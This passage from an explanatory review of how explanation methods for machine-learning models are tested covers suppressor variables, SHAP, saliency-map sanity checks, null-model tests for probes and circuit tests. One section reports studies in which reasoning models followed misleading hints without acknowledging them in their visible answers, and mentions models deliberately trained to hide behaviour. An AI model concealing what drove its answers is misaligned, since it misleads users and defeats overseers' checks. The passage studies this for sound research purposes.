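Defenders of the popular methods can reply that X2 is important to the classifier. If X2 rises by 1 and X1 stays the same, the classifier's output falls by 1.01. An engineer who read that X2 had zero importance would wrongly predict the output for nearly every change to X2, and might delete the feature and lose ten percentage points of accuracy. Woodward's account of explanation also supports the defenders, since it treats the results of interventions as explanatory, and intervening on X2 changes the output. On this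 view the scores are correct, and readers are mistaken when they take a fact about the model for a fact about the world. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* treats describing the model and describing the world as two legitimate aims, and recommends choosing between them according to the application.

Haufe and colleagues answer that examples like theirs make it unclear what "using a feature" means. If the scale's error grows from 3 kg to 5 kg, its reading drops from 67 kg to 65 kg, and the model still outputs 70 kg. Changing the error itself never affects the output, which changes only if someone edits the recorded error and leaves the reading alone. Haufe and colleagues add that people want attributions for purposes that concern the target, and that describing the model's function is not enough for those purposes.

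The scale example shows that model-based scores measure only the effect of editing a single field. Such edits do happen, for instance when a clerk corrects a typing error in Alex's file, and the gradient then gives the correct effect. Whether this is enough depends on the purpose, as two experiments in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* illustrate.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a model to predict loan default on data from LendingClub, an online lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the population average. Rankings from interventional SHAP lowered the predicted risk much more than rankings from conditional SHAP, which can credit fields the model does not use, like the company pension. This is good evidence about how to change a prediction, but the experiment could not show whether the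 applicants would have become more likely to repay.

In the other experiment, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They used a type of model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes here because it spread the credit across each group. This works well when correlated genes can stand in for one another, but a suppressor carries no information of its own, and conditional SHAP still gives it a score, as Example A shows. An attribution can therefore be "true to the data" in how it treats correlated genes but not in how it treats suppressors.

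Some researchers have wanted a single default version of SHAP. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended interventional SHAP for almost all uses, arguing that conditional SHAP confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditional SHAP for risk management, objecting that interventional SHAP runs the model on combinations of features that never occur, which can produce implausibly large scores. Neither version removes the suppressor in Example A.

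For the purposes in the table, a score that is true to the model seems enough for predicting what an edit to Alex's record would do, or for checking whether a network reads a forbidden field. It does not seem enough for discovery, which requires an association with the target. A radiologist who sees a high score on healthy tissue also cannot conclude that the network is unsound, since the network may be using that tissue to correct for the brightness of the scan. Neither kind of score seems enough for someone who wants to change the outcome. In both examples, changing X1 or X2 would have no effect on Y, even though X1 is strongly associated with it.

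### Would a readable model help?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. This removes one source of error, because the explanation is the model itself and so cannot differ from it. But readers can still misinterpret a readable model that uses a suppressor. The classifier in Example A has only two weights, and someone who computes its output by hand can still wrongly conclude that the suppressor, X2, is related to the target.

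Haufe and colleagues point out that the best linear model in each example is unique and gives the suppressor a non-zero weight, so no linear model without the suppressor is equally good. A designer who insists on fewer features could leave X2 out of Example A, but accuracy would fall by ten points. Martin and Haufe note that the curves of a GAM have the same weakness.

Rudin's advice still suits Alex. If the bank scored him with a points card, he could see exactly how to reach 50. But an analyst who reads the card as a list of reasons why people default could be misled. For example, a card might deduct points for age only because incomes tend to rise with age and the model compares each applicant's income with what is normal at that age.

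### Benchmarks with known answers

Real data rarely come with a correct explanation, so researchers have built artificial data for which they know the correct one. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and several other methods failed to reject suppressors. XAI-TRIS, a later set of image benchmarks by Clark, Wilming and Haufe, added non-linear problems. Such work has repeatedly found that heatmaps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines in a picture without using the model.

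In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether that resemblance matters. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each had one, and in the remaining version none did. They trained networks on each version and applied five attribution methods to pictures from the test set, with and without the watermark.

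The networks trained on confounded data had learned to use the watermark as a clue. Their probability of scoring a random dog above a random cat fell from 92% on similarly confounded test pictures to 79% on balanced ones, because the watermark was no longer useful. For networks trained on balanced data, it was about 89% on both. The heatmaps hardly reflected this difference. Whether a test picture contained a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave to the watermark area, while whether the watermark had been a clue during training explained at most 3%. The methods also gave the watermark much less importance when the researchers encoded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones.

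The heatmaps of networks that rely on the watermark barely differed from those of the balanced networks, which don't, so an engineer would struggle to use them to find the reliant networks. This is a problem even for someone who only wants an attribution to be true to the model. The balanced networks may use the watermarked area too, perhaps to subtract the watermark, but even if some importance there is accurate, the heatmaps still don't give the engineer a clear way to tell the networks apart.

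Attributions can still provide leads that people check by other means. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes networks that tended to classify people wearing neckties as not smiling. Heatmaps helped his team find the parts of the networks responsible. After they removed the influence of neckties, standard measures of fairness between groups improved, and that evidence does not depend on the heatmaps being right.

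Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, used a different kind of correct answer, based on how the model responds to interventions. In their image test, a network classified silhouettes of artificial birds. They deleted one part at a time, such as the beak or a wing, and took the change in the network's output as the true importance of that part. Some training birds also had parts missing, so the edited pictures were not strange to the network. A second test converted each bird's outline into a series of 1,251 or fewer numbers, and a third used a table with three features. They tested nine methods, though not all on every task. The table shows how closely each matched the true importance, where 1 is a perfect match:

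| Method | Silhouettes | Outlines as series | Three-feature table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT (compares activations with those for a reference input) | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP (estimates SHAP by sampling) | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| RISE (hides random portions of the input) | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
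| LORE (derives rules from similar cases) | – | – | 0.78 |
| T-SHAP (SHAP for stretches of time, two versions) | – | 0.39 and 0.42 | – |

For the three-feature table, the researchers defined a feature's true importance as the change in output when its value drops by one hundredth of its range. This is almost the definition of a gradient, so the gradient's score of 0.98 is unsurprising. SHAP and Integrated Gradients compare a case with a distant reference point, so their scores are lower partly because they measure something different. Results also depend on the measure used. On silhouettes, LIME had the worst match in the table but the best result, 0.93, on a measure where a random map gets 0.5. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute this to a preliminary step that separates the bird from the background.

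The two kinds of benchmark also set different correct scores for suppressors. In Example A, the correct score for X2 is zero according to Wilming and colleagues, but slightly larger than X1's according to the intervention test. No method could get a perfect score on both, so a benchmark result means little unless the reader knows which question the benchmark is meant to answer.

It is also unclear how far such results carry over to real data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues regard theirs as a complement to real-world evaluation. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* concedes that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may vary widely between fields, and recommends simulations based on realistic data from each field. A single artificial case can refute the claim that a non-zero score always indicates an association, but it can't show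 how often real charts mislead people. Alex's bank has only six features, so it could test whether each one is related to repayment without using an explanation method.

### Is XAI a problem of causal inference?

Testing features one at a time misses features that matter only in combination. Suppose a stairwell light has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up. If people set the switches at random, neither switch alone is related to the light, but together they determine it. A method with the statistical association property must give both switches a score of zero. The property is therefore too strict as a general condition for correctness, although it works for Examples A and B.

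Sometimes we can tell a suppressor from features like the switches only if we know how the data arose. Suppose a sender encrypts a one-bit message with a random one-bit key, transmitting 1 if exactly one of the two is 1 and 0 otherwise. The formula that predicts the message from the transmitted bit and the key is the same as the one that predicts the light from the switches, and the two sets of records look identical. But flipping a switch changes the light, while changing the key, which is a suppressor, never changes the message.

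Martin and Haufe build this knowledge into a modified Shapley value, cc-Shapley, which requires a diagram of what causes what. Ordinary Shapley values compare patients with the same glucose level, and among them the ones who ate more are less likely to have diabetes. cc-Shapley instead calculates what would happen if someone set the glucose level artificially. Breakfast would then have no association with diabetes, so its score is zero. By the same formula, each light switch gets a non-zero score and the secret key gets zero. In another simulated dataset, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective against diabetes, and cc-Shapley corrected this. The method depends on having the right diagram and assumes that no hidden factor influences several of the variables. In its current form, it is also too slow to use with many features and unsuitable for images.

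Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, goes much further, claiming that XAI already has a correct answer to aim for: "reality itself", in the form of a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify how each variable arises from its causes and from chance. He sorts the questions people ask into six types: two about the data, two about how the model works and two about individual decisions. He then offers a theorem that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six types accurately and completely. A second theorem is that the true model is also necessary, because anyone with a different causal model will get at least one type wrong.

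Both theorems follow closely from their premises. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model, which makes sufficiency almost automatic. For necessity, he assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions, which is nearly the conclusion. He replies that the theorems describe an ideal, just as researchers measure real classifiers against the best possible one, which they rarely have. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it means the theorems provide little independent support for the position.

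Karimi's theorems concern the process that generated the data rather than a network trained on it, and the causal model of breakfast and diabetes contains no neural network. Two networks trained on the same patients can compute different formulas, so that causal model cannot be used to explain how either one works unless someone adds the network to it. Elsewhere in the paper, Karimi does say that questions about a network belong to a causal model of the network. But the engineers already have every equation in that model. They lack a version short enough to understand, as he acknowledges when he discusses research on the internals of language models.

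His position is most convincing for discovery and for changing outcomes in the world, where the secret key shows that data and a model can be insufficient. He accepts that researchers often cannot determine the true causal model from data, and that correlations may be enough for detecting patterns or biases. He says an explanation's audience determines how much causal knowledge it requires, depending on what they want to do. The necessity theorem applies to someone who needs all six kinds of answer. If Alex only wants to know what score the network would give him with one fewer loan, the bank can find out by running the network with that change.

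## What result would show that an explanation is false?

If the bank tells Alex how one fewer loan would change his score, it risks being wrong. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a claim falsifiable if targeted tests or interventions could in principle prove it wrong. They repeat Leavitt and Morcos's (2020) complaint that heatmaps and similar pictures help researchers build intuitions, but often without committing them to a hypothesis about how the model works.

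*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) includes an explanation that a test could have refuted. The researchers asked Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight language model from Google, to explain an animation script. One function in the script takes two numbers, named "max" and "min". Given 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. One possible explanation is that the names caused the error, since they suggest the limits of a range. If so, neutral names should prevent it. When the researchers renamed the two numbers "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in 1 of 30 responses. An error rate as high as before would have shown that the explanation was false.

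*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) lists three other claims that need different tests. Mathematical analysis can refute the claim that a model's output depends only on certain concepts. A benchmark can refute the claim that a certain kind of model cannot solve a task. A user study can refute the claim that people can predict what a model will do on new inputs.

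### Heatmaps of an untrained network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned, as most users assume. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and computed the heatmap for the same picture again. If the two maps look alike, the method cannot help anyone debug the network, because it gives nearly the same result for a network that has learned nothing.

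They randomised the weights in two ways. In the cascading version, they started with the layer nearest the output and worked down until they had randomised every layer. In the other version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact. In a separate test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, although it could only guess the labels of new pictures. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a method gives the same heatmap of a CT scan whether the network was trained on correct or shuffled diagnoses, the heatmap explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

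The plain gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which highlights the regions that matter most to a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. This method is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, which makes the pictures cleaner.

In Integrated Gradients maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation. The pixels also stayed in a similar order when ranked by the size of their scores, but the signs were scrambled, and the rank correlation fell to about zero when Adebayo and colleagues included them. The picture itself shows through because the method multiplies the input by a kind of average gradient. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst who judges by eye could accept a map from a network trained on random labels. Even an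 edge detector produced pictures very similar to those of the methods that failed.

### When the test is at fault

A method can also fail because of a flaw in the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that some of the pictures used in the 2018 test contained a single handwritten digit on a blank background. A trained network relies on the digit, and a random network may also respond mainly to it because the rest of the picture is blank. Similar maps could then be correct for both networks.

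Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct maps differ. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the espresso and ignore the baboon. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted both objects for networks without this training, but only the espresso for the trained network. But their evidence consists of example maps, and Adebayo and colleagues had warned against judging maps by eye.

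Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise how the check measures similarity. Two maps of pure noise have nothing in common, so noise scores extremely well, and gradient maps are noisy. They also show that parts of a correct map should sometimes stay the same after randomisation. If the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, ignore the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it, so a correct map leaves the lake blank whether or not the upper layers are random. When Binder and colleagues instead covered parts of each picture with a blurred copy and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient.

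The argument about the lake does not apply at the end of the cascade, where no trained layers remain and guided backpropagation still gave nearly the same maps. Researchers still use the check in modified form. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports results for full randomisation and leaves out one of the original similarity measures because of Binder and colleagues' criticism.

Whether a method appears to pass a randomisation test can depend on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares the maps of a new method before and after full randomisation. Their cosine similarity is 0.963, where 1 means identical up to scale, so the method appears to fail. But it appears to pass on rank correlation, which is −0.163, because the two maps order the parts of the image quite differently. Rank correlation is the better guide here because smooth maps have a high cosine similarity almost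 regardless of how they order the parts of the image.

One remedy is to spell out how a test works. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) divides a faithfulness test into three choices: which inputs to compare, how to judge the model's response to each comparison, and how to combine the judgements. Two tests that differ in any of these can give different results for the same explanation, even when nobody has made a mistake.

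Researchers can also test the metrics used to judge whether an explanation is faithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) measures how often a metric scores a faithful explanation higher than an unfaithful one. It uses models that researchers have edited, so the researchers know which explanation is faithful. For example, a model might deny that Rihanna is a researcher because it has stored the fact that she is a singer. A metric makes an error if it scores an explanation about how many albums she has sold higher than one that says she is a singer. If a metric often makes such errors, a bad score from it is weak evidence against an explanation.

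### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. A scan covers many small regions, and unless the analysis corrects for testing them all, some will seem to respond by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" to mean any case where an analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. It cites examples for feature attributions, probes, SAEs and circuits, and proposes a statistical test that extends the idea of the 2018 check to all four.

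The researcher first chooses a statistic T that measures how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy. She then builds B null models, which are comparison systems that lack the mechanism in question, such as copies of the network with random weights. She applies the whole method to each of them, including the training of a new probe, and computes

p = (1 + number of null models with T at least as high as the real model's) / (B + 1)

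Suppose the bank's probe for letters that mention losing a job is right 90% of the time. The bank trains the same kind of probe on 100 networks with random weights, and 3 of those probes do at least as well. Then p = (1 + 3) / (100 + 1) = 4/101, or about 0.04.

The added ones count the real network as a member of the group. If training had made no difference, the real network would be equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, so its chance of ranking in the top four would be 4/101. The added ones also prevent p from being zero. With 20 null models, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

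*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three experiments with probes, each using 100 null models.

The researchers trained probes on BERT, a Google language model from 2018, to detect whether a film review was positive or negative. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on random networks. A random network still gives each word its own set of numbers, so a probe can learn that "awful" suggests a negative review. Doing better than guessing is therefore poor evidence that BERT learned about sentiment. BERT may still have learned something about it, because the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, and a larger experiment might confirm that advantage.

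Probes on BERT also had to label words as nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Only probes on the middle layers did better than probes on random networks, and by much less than they beat a simple baseline. The other layers also contain this information, but so do the random networks, because much of it comes with the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers.

The third set of probes had to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the activations of a small language model, Pythia-160m. Here the null models kept the trained embeddings (the numbers that represent each piece of a word at the input) and had random weights everywhere else. The raw embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, meaning they accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly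 better, but so consistently that the final layers were about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. The network learns something about geography in its layers, but much of what a probe finds there was already in the embeddings.

The salmon's original problem can return when researchers test many layers. If tests on BERT's 12 layers were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one layer would pass at the 0.05 level by luck. The usual correction divides the threshold by 12, which gives about 0.0042. With 100 null models, p cannot fall below 0.0099, so no layer could pass the corrected threshold unless the researcher used at least 239 null models.

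### Is a random network too easy to beat?

A network with random weights cannot write a sentence, so a trained network easily differs from it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this "a low bar". The test is harder to pass if the null model resembles the real one in everything except the mechanism in question. For example, the geography test kept the embeddings because it asked what the later layers add. A copy of the network saved partway through training could show whether a mechanism appears early or late.

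Suppose Alex's bank has trained a general language model further on its loan files and claims that this taught the model to notice job losses. The original model is then a much better comparison than one with random weights. If a probe for job losses does equally well on the original model and the bank's version, the extra training probably isn't why the probe works.

Outperforming even a good null model rules out only that one alternative. Two incompatible explanations can both outperform it, and whether the evidence can distinguish between them is a question of identifiability.

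### Hypothesis tests for circuits

For a circuit, researchers can draw the comparison from the same trained network. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, examined six published circuits. Two came from networks that researchers had built by hand to contain a known circuit, and four from trained networks:

- The induction circuit continues a repeated pattern, such as adding "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs".
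- The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.
- The indirect-object circuit completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
- The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

An ideal circuit would pass three strict tests. First, it should be as good at the task as the whole model, so that each does better than the other about half the time. Second, if the circuit is removed, the performance of the rest of the model should be statistically independent of the full model's performance. Third, the circuit should contain no unnecessary connections. To judge whether a connection is necessary, Shi and colleagues compared the effect of removing it with the effect of removing a randomly added connection, which they assumed to be useless.

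| Circuit | As good as the whole model | Nothing relevant left without it | No unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

In these tests the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes if the data don't refute that hypothesis. With too little data, a bad circuit would also pass. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens in the first two tests, so the failures in the table are stronger evidence than the passes.

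An easier test compares a circuit with random subsets of the network. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random subsets did, even subsets containing 90% of the network's connections. So although neither circuit is the complete mechanism, both are far from arbitrary. Shi and colleagues could also remove about half the connections in the greater-than circuit, and a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little effect.

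Shi and colleagues also found a problem with the common practice of disabling a circuit and citing the damage as proof that it matters. They disabled the greater-than and indirect-object circuits by replacing their activations with those from a slightly altered sentence. This did more damage than replacing the activations throughout the model. The anomaly disappeared when they set the activations to zero instead, so the amount of damage depends partly on how researchers disable the circuit.

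*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses mistakes made during an experiment, such as finding too many successes by watching the results come in and stopping when they look good. The method requires the researcher to state the estimand first, as the average of a score over specified inputs and interventions. Its statistical guarantees then hold however often she checks the results. Applied to indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, the method confirmed claims of high fidelity but showed when an apparent difference between methods lacked statistical support. These findings are compatible with the failures in the table, because a circuit can match the model closely on average and still do consistently a little worse.

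### Thresholds fixed in advance

A researcher who decides after the experiment what counts as failure can rescue almost any explanation. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical thresholds before analysing a network of about 104,000 parameters that checks whether brackets match:

- The explanation's outputs must be almost the same as the network's, with a KL divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) below 0.0001.
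- Its weights must match the network's, with a mean squared error below 0.001.
- Its predictions of what happens when one component's activity is set to its average must have a correlation above 0.99 with the measured effects.
- Its predictions of how much performance falls when one component is disabled must also reach 0.99.

The explanation missed the first threshold, with a divergence 1.74 times the limit. It met the other three but, as McCann acknowledges, could not have missed them. McCann had built the explanation from the trained network's own weights, so the weights matched automatically. For the last two thresholds, McCann's original prediction method did badly, with predictions that were negatively correlated with the measurements in three of five networks. McCann replaced it with a version of Integrated Gradients whose predictions must mathematically equal the measured effect,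 apart from rounding.

The thresholds became a real test when McCann applied the explanation to other networks trained on the same task. The explanation clearly failed, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69, which led McCann to a new hypothesis about how such networks differ internally. McCann argues that a researcher who misses a preset threshold cannot quietly switch to a weaker claim. That seems right, but the case also shows that researchers need to set the method in advance along with the threshold, and that someone should check beforehand whether the explanation could fail.

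### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Researchers can test the claim that a chain of thought contains whatever determined the answer. The hint experiments described earlier are one way to do so. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports a large version with 12 open-weight reasoning models, which checked both their "thinking" text and the answer that users see. Young collected 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer.

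In 11.8% of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint in neither its thinking nor its visible answer, and in more than half, it did not acknowledge the hint in the visible answer. The rates varied with the hint. Models acknowledged a professor's opinion in both texts 58.8% of the time, but they mentioned hints that Young classifies as unethical mostly in the thinking alone. The rates varied even more between models. The share of cases in which the thinking mentioned the hint but the answer did not ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. If Alex's bank used such a model and sent him only the visible answer, he could easily miss what had really influenced it.

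*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so an omission may make an explanation incomplete rather than false. This is fair if the claim is only that the written reasons played a part in the answer. It does not help someone who reads the reasoning to check whether anything improper affected the answer, because that reader needs to rule out omissions. A model may also make the reverse error and mention a hint that did not influence it.

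*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates three conditions that a single hint test does not distinguish. They would apply to the bank's model roughly as follows. The reasoning is sufficient if it determines the recommendation when the model no longer has access to Alex's file. It is complete if restoring access to the file adds nothing relevant to the recommendation. It is necessary if altering the reasoning changes the recommendation. Sensible reasoning could fail the last condition because the model took its answer straight from the file. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites 2026 work on such "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

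An explanation can also be tested by whether it helps someone predict the model's behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives a second model the first model's answer and explanation, then asks it to predict how the first model would respond to a related case. If the bank's model gives two late payments as the reason for a poor result, the second model should predict a better result for the same applicant with none. Explanations improved the predictions for every model tested. This is consistent with Young's results, since explanations can be informative on average and still omit the decisive influence in a particular case.

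Karvonen and colleagues applied a similar standard to tools that read activations. An AI agent searched real conversations for odd behaviour, such as Gemma's mistake about the range, and tested edits to the prompt, with 30 responses to each version. The researchers counted the claim that an edit matters as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. They discarded the cases in between. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, then judged which claims were true, either from the conversation alone or with the help of one tool, which was an SAE or one of two tools that describe activations in words.

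None of the tools improved Claude's judgements about either of the two models in the experiment. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier experiments, in which researchers deliberately trained a model to hide some behaviour. The tools may have failed here partly because their outputs usually included both the edited concept and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. One tool's outputs included such a statement for only 0.6% of the true claims. The experiment excluded methods that intervene on activations, such as those used to find circuits, because they could have let Claude come close to running the test instead of predicting its result.

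### A scorecard for four families of methods

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods on whether they are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A method is reproducible if it finds the same mechanisms in repeated runs and after small changes, and predictive if its findings let researchers anticipate failures nobody has seen yet. One family is concept bottleneck models, which are networks that first predict concepts chosen by experts and then base their output on those concepts. Another is attention, which covers explanations based on how much weight a language model gives to each word as it processes a text.

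| Family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three standards. For SAEs, Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that researchers found in chat conversations but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. Concept bottleneck models do better on falsifiability because an expert can correct a concept and see whether the output improves, as happened with X-rays of arthritic knees, but the concepts often don't transfer to another task.

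The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. The researchers give no scoring rule, and five of the twelve entries are "maybe". The BERT experiments also qualify the "yes" for probing, because a probe on a random network can be reproducible too. Strictly speaking, only claims are falsifiable, not methods. For example, someone might use attention to claim that "The model gave weight to the word 'late', so that word lowered Alex's score". The bank can refute this claim by deleting the word and finding that the score doesn't rise. The table describes how researchers usually use these methods better than it describes what the methods allow.

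Demanding a refutable claim from the start would also rule out useful work. Feldmann and colleagues had no hypothesis about caffeine until they looked at the atoms their method highlighted. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory research from its requirements for this reason. The exemption covers finding a hypothesis but not confirming it with the same data, which is why Boge and Mosig ask for evidence from elsewhere. An engineer at Alex's bank can browse an SAE's features without a plan and notice one that seems to respond to job losses. Before she reports it, she can write down what the feature should do, choose the null models and the threshold, and test it on letters she hasn't read.

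## Can the evidence single out one explanation?

Suppose the engineer's test succeeds, and her SAE feature responds to job losses in letters she has never read. A different explanation might also have passed that test. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a real case in which two research groups studied the same model on the same algorithmic task. The groups proposed contradictory mechanisms, though each explanation looked valid.

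Statisticians have terms for this problem. Suppose a couple applies for a joint loan, the form gives only their household income of £50,000, and the bank wants to know how much the first applicant earns. The first applicant's income is the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question if it could be computed without error. The form is consistent with incomes of £30,000 and £20,000, £45,000 and £5,000, or any other pair with the same sum. These pairs form an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that fit the available evidence equally well. The household's income is identifiable from the form because it is the same for every pair in the class, but the first applicant's income is not identifiable because it differs between pairs.

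A new kind of evidence might help where reading the form more carefully will not. If the bank learns that the first applicant earns £10,000 more than the second, only one pair is left. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. They look and weigh the same, so only someone with a magnet can tell which is which.

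### Questions, candidates and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* builds a framework for explaining networks on this idea. A researcher has to specify three things:

- μ is a probability distribution over questions about the network. Some questions concern its ordinary behaviour, and others concern interventions, such as "What would the model recommend if we set this activation to zero?"
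- E is the class of allowed explanations, such as all circuits or all linear probes.
- D measures the error, meaning the distance between the network's actual answer to a question and the answer that follows from an explanation.

The risk of an explanation e is its average error over questions q drawn from μ:

L(e) = average of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The best explanation is the one with the lowest risk. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest risk, apart from differences researchers have agreed to ignore. If several explanations tie for the lowest risk, the researcher should report all of them, not just the one her method found.

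Familiar measures are special cases of this framework. For linear probe accuracy, μ covers only observed activations, E contains the linear probes, and D counts wrong labels. Bordt and colleagues' view of explanations as statistics also fits, as long as the questions concern ordinary behaviour. The framework adds interventions because a claim such as "this component carries out this step" is about what would happen if someone changed the component.

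The framework also separates problems that need different remedies. If even the best explanation in E has a high risk, none of them is adequate, and the researcher should allow other kinds of explanation. If the results vary from run to run because she has too little data, she should collect more, but more data of the same kind will not break a tie between explanations.

### Two routes to one answer

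Ties can occur even in a tiny network. Suppose the bank's model reads a letter that either mentions a job loss (X = 1) or does not (X = 0), and that half of all letters do. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the model recommends declining the applicant (Y = 1) if at least one of them is on:

A = X, B = X, Y = A OR B

An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyses this network in abstract form. The four candidate explanations are the circuits {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit. The usual test of a circuit is to switch off everything outside it and compare the output with the full network's. {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce every recommendation. The empty circuit fails because it never recommends declining anyone. A preference for small circuits eliminates {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping A and B would leave the network unchanged, so no preference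 that treats them alike can break the tie.

This matters if the bank wants the model to stop penalising job losses. If engineers found {A} and removed A, the model would still decline the same applicants through B.

Questions about single components break the tie. The table shows the share of letters for which each circuit gives the wrong answer:

| Question | {A} | {B} | {A, B} | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
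| What is the output with no intervention? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| What if A is always on? | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| What if A is always off? | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| What if B is always on? | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| What if B is always off? | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Risk, if all five count equally | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |

With A always on, for example, the real network declines everyone. Circuit {B} does not contain A, so it implies no change, which is wrong for the half of letters that mention no job loss. Only {A, B} makes no errors, so the preference for small circuits had eliminated the correct explanation.

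A researcher can still misread interventions if she doesn't compare their results with what each explanation implies. If she switches off A alone, then B alone, and sees no change either time, she may conclude that neither matters. Maya's loan approval had the same structure, since she would still have been approved if she had lost only her job or only her guarantor.

In such cases, which philosophers call overdetermination, several causes are each enough to produce the effect. The remedy is to ask more questions, as in the table. Ties can also come from underspecification, where E is so broad that many explanations fit the data, and the remedy is to narrow E. Narrowing μ does not help, because if some explanation answers every question correctly, dropping questions can only add rivals. Separating the rivals is difficult in a large network because nobody knows in advance which interventions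 will do it.

### Three rungs of evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort questions by the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Evidence from one rung is not in general enough to answer questions on a higher one. Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

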